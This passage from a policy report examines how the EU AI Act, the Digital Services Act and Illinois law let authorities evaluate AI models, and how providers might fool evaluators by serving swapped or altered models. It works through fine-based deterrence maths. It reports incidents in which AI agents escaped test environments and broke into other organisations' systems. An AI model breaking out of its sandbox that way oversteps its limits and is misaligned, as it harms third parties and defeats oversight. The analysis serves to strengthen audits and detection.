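| Declared type of model | A true declaration | It can inspect the source code and fine a provider for misleading information |
| Hidden questions | A provider that can't tell what she asked | It can have the logging of its access switched off |
| Later checks | Notice of changes, or a duty to keep the audited version | It can check the servers again, but must make a new request if the first has expired |

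The provider must give evaluators access to the model concerned, free of technical or other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, though no provision expressly forbids showing them a different model. Under *Article 101*, also in the European Commission's text, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access or supplies misleading information. A provider that connected evaluators to a specially prepared model would very probably break these rules. If it altered only a few answers, the case would be less clear, and the Commission would have to detect the changes before it could act.

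The formal procedure gives the provider plenty of warning. The AI Office has to consult a board of member states' representatives before an evaluation, and its request for access must state the purpose, the reasons and a deadline. The European Commission also describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool. The power to switch off logging partly offsets this warning, because the provider may know an evaluation is under way without knowing the questions. However, the questions still pass through the provider's machines, so the evaluators would have to check that logging is off. Article 92 does not stop officials from also asking questions through ordinary accounts and comparing those answers with the official ones.

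The weakest point is that neither text obliges a provider to keep serving the version that the Commission evaluated. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider misled it or if the risks change significantly, but a routine update may meet neither condition. The Commission can make a provider's own commitments legally binding, so one possible solution is to accept a promise to serve only evaluated versions and to announce every change. It would then have grounds to reopen the case if the provider broke the promise.

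So far the Commission has publicly used only the mildest of these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. One set covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies must report such incidents, but that her staff had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e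 Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In those cases, a legal duty to answer truthfully is of limited use.

The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This would make it harder for providers to alter answers during an evaluation. The Act may not cover models before their release, however. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so some experts think it doesn't apply to the escapes. In a Commission official's view, it can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market.

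### Platforms, lenders and American states

These powers don't cover the lender in this report's examples unless it also provides a general-purpose model. National authorities enforce the Act for most other AI systems, according to Mondaq. So the EU's strongest evaluation powers apply to large language models, while most formal results on manipulation concern yes-or-no classifiers like the lender's.

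A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Tlaie and Farrell note that the auditors get comprehensive access to source code and relevant data. Platforms must not hamper or undermine the audit, which is a more direct ban on deception than anything in the AI Act's rules on evaluation. The Commission can inspect a platform's premises and demand explanations of its algorithms, and approved researchers can request data. But the company hires the auditor and knows the audit is coming, and the law doesn't stop it from changing the system between audits.

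Illinois SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. At the previous section's rough estimate of 2.4 changes per service per year, the audited version would stay unchanged for only about five months on average. An annual audit therefore needs a rule for versions released between audits, such as requiring a public version log and a test of every substantial change.

### Evaluators inside the company

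In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines these as independent outsiders with employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Their long stay is their main advantage in preventing manipulation, because an evaluator who can follow changes to the live service is much better placed to notice a swapped model than one who visits once a year.

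A pledge is weaker than a legal power, though, because the company can narrow the access or end it. The details that would determine the evaluators' independence also remain open. On 27 November the Commission invited experts to discuss them at an online workshop planned for January 2027. The Commission asks whether evaluators should see deployment logs and models used only inside the company, who should settle disputes about the scope of their work, and on what grounds a provider may delay or censor a report. It also raises the possibility of rotating evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods, presumably because people who work alongside a company's staff for months may come to depend on their goodwill.

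To guard against manipulation, auditors most need the right to disclose publicly what the provider refused to show them. If they must keep refusals confidential, the public can't distinguish a thorough audit from one in which the provider withheld access to the live service. Auditors also need access to the systems that serve users, since if they see only research models, they can't tell whether customers get the same models.

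### How large the penalty has to be

No method catches every deception, so the penalty has to make up for the cases that go undetected. If a provider gains G by cheating and gets caught with probability p, a fine F makes cheating unprofitable on average when

p × F > G, or F > G / p.

In the earlier example of a lender that altered 2 of 400 answers, 50 spot checks had about a 22% chance of catching it. To deter the lender, the fine would have to exceed about 4.5 times the gain (1/0.22). If the lender also had to give up the gain when caught, a fine of about 3.5 times the gain would be enough.

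The AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table's last column shows the largest gain that a 3% fine could offset.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed, as a multiple of the gain | Largest gain deterred, as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 0.15% |
| 22% | 4.5 | 0.66% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 1.2% |
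| 92% | 1.1 | 2.8% |

Suppose a provider with a turnover of €10 billion can save €100 million a year by evading an audit. The maximum fine is €300 million, but at a 22% chance of detection the expected fine is only €66 million, so cheating is profitable. With four independent audits a year, each with the same chance of detection, a provider that cheated in all of them would have a 63% chance of being caught. The expected fine would then be about €189 million, which is more than the provider would save.

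These figures assume that every detection leads to the maximum fine. If the authority could prove only half of the cases it detected, the required multiple at 22% would double to about 9. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of an offence, but not how likely the provider was to escape punishment. But the Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the market, which could cost the provider far more than 3% of turnover.

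The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after an offence, or after the offence ends if it is continuing, and investigative steps can extend this limit to ten years. Signed answers and old model versions can therefore still serve as evidence against a provider years later, if someone has kept them.

Heavy fines also make false accusations more costly. If an authority fined providers €300 million whenever they failed a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest provider would lose €15 million per test on average. A fine should therefore require stronger evidence, such as an opened commitment that contradicts a signed answer.
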